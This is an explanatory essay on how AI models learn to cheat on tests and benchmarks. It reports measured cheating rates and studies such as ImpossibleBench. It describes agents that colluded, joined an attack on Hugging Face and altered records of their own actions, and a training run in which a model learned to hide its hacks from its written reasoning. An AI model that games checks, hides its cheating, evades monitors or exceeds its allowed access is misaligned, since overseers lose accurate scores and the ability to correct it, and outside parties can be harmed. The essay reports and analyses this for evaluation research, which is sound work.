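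### How training on a score teaches a model to exploit it

Developers use *reinforcement learning* to train models on tasks such as programming. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic scorer marks each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. *Background*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, explains that developers have to design these tasks carefully, or the model may learn an unintended solution that earns a high reward.

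Suppose the task is to write a function that tells whether a number is prime, and the scorer only tries the numbers from 2 to 10. A function that looks for divisors gets full marks. So does one that answers "prime" for 2, 3, 5 and 7 and "not prime" for everything else, though it gets 11 wrong. Training on these scores encourages both.

How far the exploit spreads depends on how hard the honest solution is. Say that 1% of a model's attempts use an exploit that always passes, and that each round of attempts has the same mix as the successful attempts of the round before. If s is the share of attempts that use the exploit and p is the chance that an honest attempt passes, then

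new share of exploits = s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × p)

| Honest attempts that pass | Exploits at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 1% | 4.8% | 20% |
| 2% | 1% | 34% | 96% |

The arithmetic shows why hard tasks are the dangerous ones, although real training changes a model much more gradually, and developers look for and remove exploits. Careless methods spread in much the same way in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, where nobody had to intend to cheat either.

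IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which models applied exploits learned in training to new tasks, and researchers could pass those exploits on to other models. The models used exploits more often as their real capabilities improved.

Reinforcement learning may not be the main source of cheating in every model, though. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traces most of the safety-relevant traits it measured to earlier stages, in which a model learns to predict text and then to imitate examples. One of its tests checked whether the model cheats on a programming problem. The two findings are compatible if some of the imitated examples contain exploits, but that is a guess. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research,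 proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, because the debate has so far relied mostly on qualitative arguments.

### How often models cheat

METR, a research group that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7% of its runs on a large set of tasks called HCAST. On a second set, RE-Bench, it did so more than 43 times as often, which implies about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, it exploited the scoring in every run. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring program. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different software to run the model.

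The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used an AI tool to search the logs of its past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that models succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of security exercises, and 4.8% of logs from an internal version of CVE-Bench, another security benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, 0.1% of logs contained a success that came from looking up the answer, and 0.2% contained one that came from getting around the scorer. These figures are lower bounds because the tool can miss cases.

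Cheating this rare hardly changes a score, but it isn't spread evenly across models. On Cybench, NIST attributes three of the four cases to GPT-5 and one to o3. Models that keep to the intent of the task are therefore at a slight disadvantage on a leaderboard. The effect can also be larger than in CAISI's figures. NIST cites a Scale AI finding that models with internet search scored about 15% lower once testers blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks.

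*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) detects cheating without searching logs. It takes ordinary programming tasks and changes the tests so that they contradict the instructions. In the simplest example, the model has to write a function that recognises primes, but the test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. The model is told to follow the instructions, so it can pass only by cheating. One way to pass is to write a correct function and add a line that gives the wrong answer for 7.

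GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on SWE-bench when a single expected answer was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected answer. When Zhong and colleagues allowed up to ten submissions, with feedback after each failure, the average pass rate across all the models rose from 33% to 38% on the impossible tasks and from 80% to 83% on the original tasks. The extra chances increased both honest successes and cheating, much as a higher reward does in the toy model.

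The British institute later counted attempts to cheat, including failed ones, in 475 runs of security exercises for each of five models. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, with the others in between, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and it knows of no published result that cheating has inflated.

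The newest figures come from Gray Swan, an AI security company that launched a public tracker in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) also reports rates of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using, which is bad behaviour but not obviously a way to inflate a score.

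| Source | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | HCAST runs in which o3 exploited the scoring | 0.7% |
| Hamin and Edelman, 2025 | Past runs that succeeded through cheating | 0.1% to 4.8% |
| Zhong and colleagues, 2025 | Impossible SWE-bench tasks that GPT-5 passed | 54% and 76% |
| AISI, 2026 | Security runs with an attempt to cheat | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Faisal, 2026 | Gray Swan scenarios with reward hacking | 0.8% to 62.8% |

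This table can't be read as a trend, because each row counts something different. The high rates mostly come from tests that make cheating tempting or leave no honest way to succeed. Rates in ordinary use are probably much lower. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that when OpenAI measured GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour on OpenAI employees' coding tasks, the most common kind occurred in about 0.25% of tasks.

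Tasks can also be impossible by accident. In the most striking case the British institute describes, staff set up a task wrongly and made it unsolvable, and a model then tried persistently to get into the institute's own evaluation systems. The closest parallel in science is probably the Chinese hospital doctors for whom writing an honest paper was nearly impossible.

### Perfect scores and impossible speeds

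A team at Berkeley tested how high a model could score on eight benchmarks for AI agents by cheating alone. Machine Herald (2026) reports that the team's exploits scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) and Terminal-Bench (89 tasks) by interfering with the scoring instead of solving the tasks. A perfect score on these two benchmarks therefore couldn't establish that a model had any ability unless someone also checked what it had done. The audit doesn't show that any published score was obtained this way, because the team was deliberately trying to break the benchmarks.

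A subtler case came from database research in November 2026. TPC-H is a standard benchmark that measures how fast a database system answers 22 queries about a fictional company's customers and orders. The GenDB-V project had AI agents write database code for this benchmark and reported speeds 22 to 61 times those of two leading systems, Umbra and DuckDB.

Thomas Neumann, who develops Umbra, didn't believe this was ordinary query processing, and he explains why in Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026). Umbra ran all the queries in about 540 milliseconds on his machine, and just reading the data from memory takes about 280 milliseconds. A system that does the same work can therefore be about twice as fast, perhaps a little more with better compression, but not 22 times as fast.

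He found that most of the gain came from data structures that the agents had designed for individual queries and that the system prepared before timing began. A second version without this preparation was still about three times as fast as the established systems. In that version, the agents had used their knowledge of the program that generates the benchmark's data. The program numbers customers and orders in a regular pattern, so the code could calculate where a record was instead of searching for it. If a real company deleted a single order, the pattern would break and the code would probably fall back on a very slow method.

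GenDB-V's answers are always right, because its creators require a formal proof that each program is correct for any data of the same form. But the proof doesn't show how fast the program will run on other data, which someone choosing a database wants to know.

Jiale Lao, one of the researchers, replied under the post that Neumann's observations were correct. He agreed that guessing the generator's numbering was unfair and promised to stop the agents from doing it. He defended the rest, saying the project aims to build a specialised system for a customer whose queries are known in advance, and he pointed to one storage design by the agents that any database could use. Neumann wasn't satisfied, since the paper's title tells people to stop handcrafting their engines. Lao's distinction between guessing the numbering and specialising for known queries seems right to me only if the customer's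 workload is fixed, and the title promised more than a system for fixed workloads.

### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a security benchmark. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to get the answers.

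Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They had already found a way to produce answers that would have passed, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had got them. They spent much of their effort on defeating this check, including research into altering the records of their own actions, though METR believes OpenAI had no such check in place. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

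This is the best evidence so far for the adaptation view, because no person chose the strategy and the agents targeted the measurement itself. It is also an extreme case, since the agents that communicated were a small minority of those OpenAI launched, and one of the models involved was unusually persistent and had not been released. The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

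### A penalty for admitting it

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer can search that text for signs of cheating. Developers may be tempted to penalise those signs in training as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning.

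Over the course of the run, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the same period, so anyone who tracked only those terms would have thought the problem was going away.

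If the number of hacks rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. By this rough calculation, hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned openly fell only from 89 to 80. The model's use of words about cheating therefore fell far more than the number of hacks it acknowledged.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about hacking, but not that it caused the increase in hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

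Science has a similar problem when journals punish only the fraud that is easy to see. Journals can catch a paper mill that reuses an image, so mills have a reason to make a new image each time. Retractions for duplicated images could then fall while mills kept selling fraudulent papers.

The comparison fails in an important way, however, because a duplicated image is part of the fraud, while a model's written reasoning can reveal that it cheated. A journal that punishes duplicated images at least makes fraud harder, but penalizing the model's reasoning can remove the evidence without making cheating any harder. India's university ranking, which deducts marks for retracted papers, is a better match because it too can punish an institution for bringing a problem to light. The AI case also doesn't require anyone to decide to hide anything. A paper mill changes its methods because its owner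 wants to avoid being caught, whereas training can make a model stop mentioning hacks simply because the attempts that mentioned them scored lower.

### What a model shares with a dishonest researcher

A doctor who buys a paper knows he didn't write it, but it is much harder to tell what a model "knows" about its own cheating. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability, and whether partial success earned points, so the gaming was more than a blind habit. But models in the British tests described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and some may have misunderstood the rules. NIST avoids the question by checking only whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent. This is sensible for measurement because the score is equally misleading whether or not the model knew it was cheating.

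Dismissals and funding bans have no obvious equivalent for a model, which has no career to lose. The reward in training is a number that changes the model's weights, and the model may keep using shortcuts after its release, when nobody is giving it rewards. But the company that makes the model gains customers from a high score and can lose them if the cheating comes out, so a government can still deter the company from publishing a score it knows is false.

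Deterrence seems to work on models to some extent. OpenAI has published reasoning in which a model considered using code against instructions, realised that someone would be able to see it, and decided to obey. But a reprimand has no lasting effect unless it leads to retraining. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which examined 8,600 real coding transcripts, describes agents that apologise when a user catches them and then go straight back to cheating. In July, agents that believed somebody was checking responded by working on faking the evidence.

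A paper mill needs weeks or months to get a fake into a journal, while an agent can try one exploit after another within a single run. A company also runs thousands of copies of the same model, and they all share its weaknesses. The July agents pooled what they learned, and some risked failing their own task to run experiments that would help the rest. But a developer who trains a habit out of a model changes every copy, whereas a university that disciplines one professor can only hope that the others take notice.

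### Whether better models cheat more

The adaptation view predicts that gaming will get worse as models improve. Zhong and colleagues and the IBM team both found that more capable models generally cheated more. But Anthropic's newer models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The British institute found no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and thinks that a developer's training methods matter a great deal. In Gray Swan's results, the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make the two strongest public models.

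So frequent cheating isn't an inevitable result of capability. Gray Swan's figures still warrant some caution, because a model trained to avoid familiar kinds of cheating might score well and still cheat in new ways. The tracker is also now a public ranking, which gives companies a reason to tune their models for it. A low rate may also be less reassuring in a very capable model, because its remaining cheating could be harder to detect and do more damage.

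### Better tests and better instructions

Small changes to the instructions can greatly change how often a model cheats. When Zhong and colleagues told GPT-5 to implement a function and pass all the tests, it cheated on 92% of the short tasks with contradictory tests. When they told it to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, the rate fell to 1%. With the same stricter wording, o3 still cheated on 33% of the tasks.

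On the harder SWE-bench tasks, ImpossibleBench gave models the option to stop and ask for a human. This lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. An honest alternative to cheating could also help in science, for example if hospitals promoted good doctors who had published nothing.

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks, because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored their performance on the original tasks but stopped only some of the cheating. Another group repaired the loopholes in its own security benchmark, and *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that agents' success rates fell as a result, so the old scores had evidently depended in part on exploiting those loopholes.

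Evaluators can also look for cheating afterwards, as Hamin and Edelman recommend, but this is less reliable. In the ImpossibleBench study, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short tasks but only 42% to 65% on complex tasks, which are closer to real work.

Even an evaluator that catches every case of cheating has to decide how to score them. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. Counting the cheating as success gives 60%, and counting it as failure gives 40%. The model's real ability is somewhere in between, since it might have solved some of those 20 tasks honestly if it had tried. METR had this kind of problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated so much that METR couldn't get a usable measurement. An evaluator can close the loophole and run the test again, but that takes time, and the British institute worries that outside testers will have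 less time as companies release models faster.
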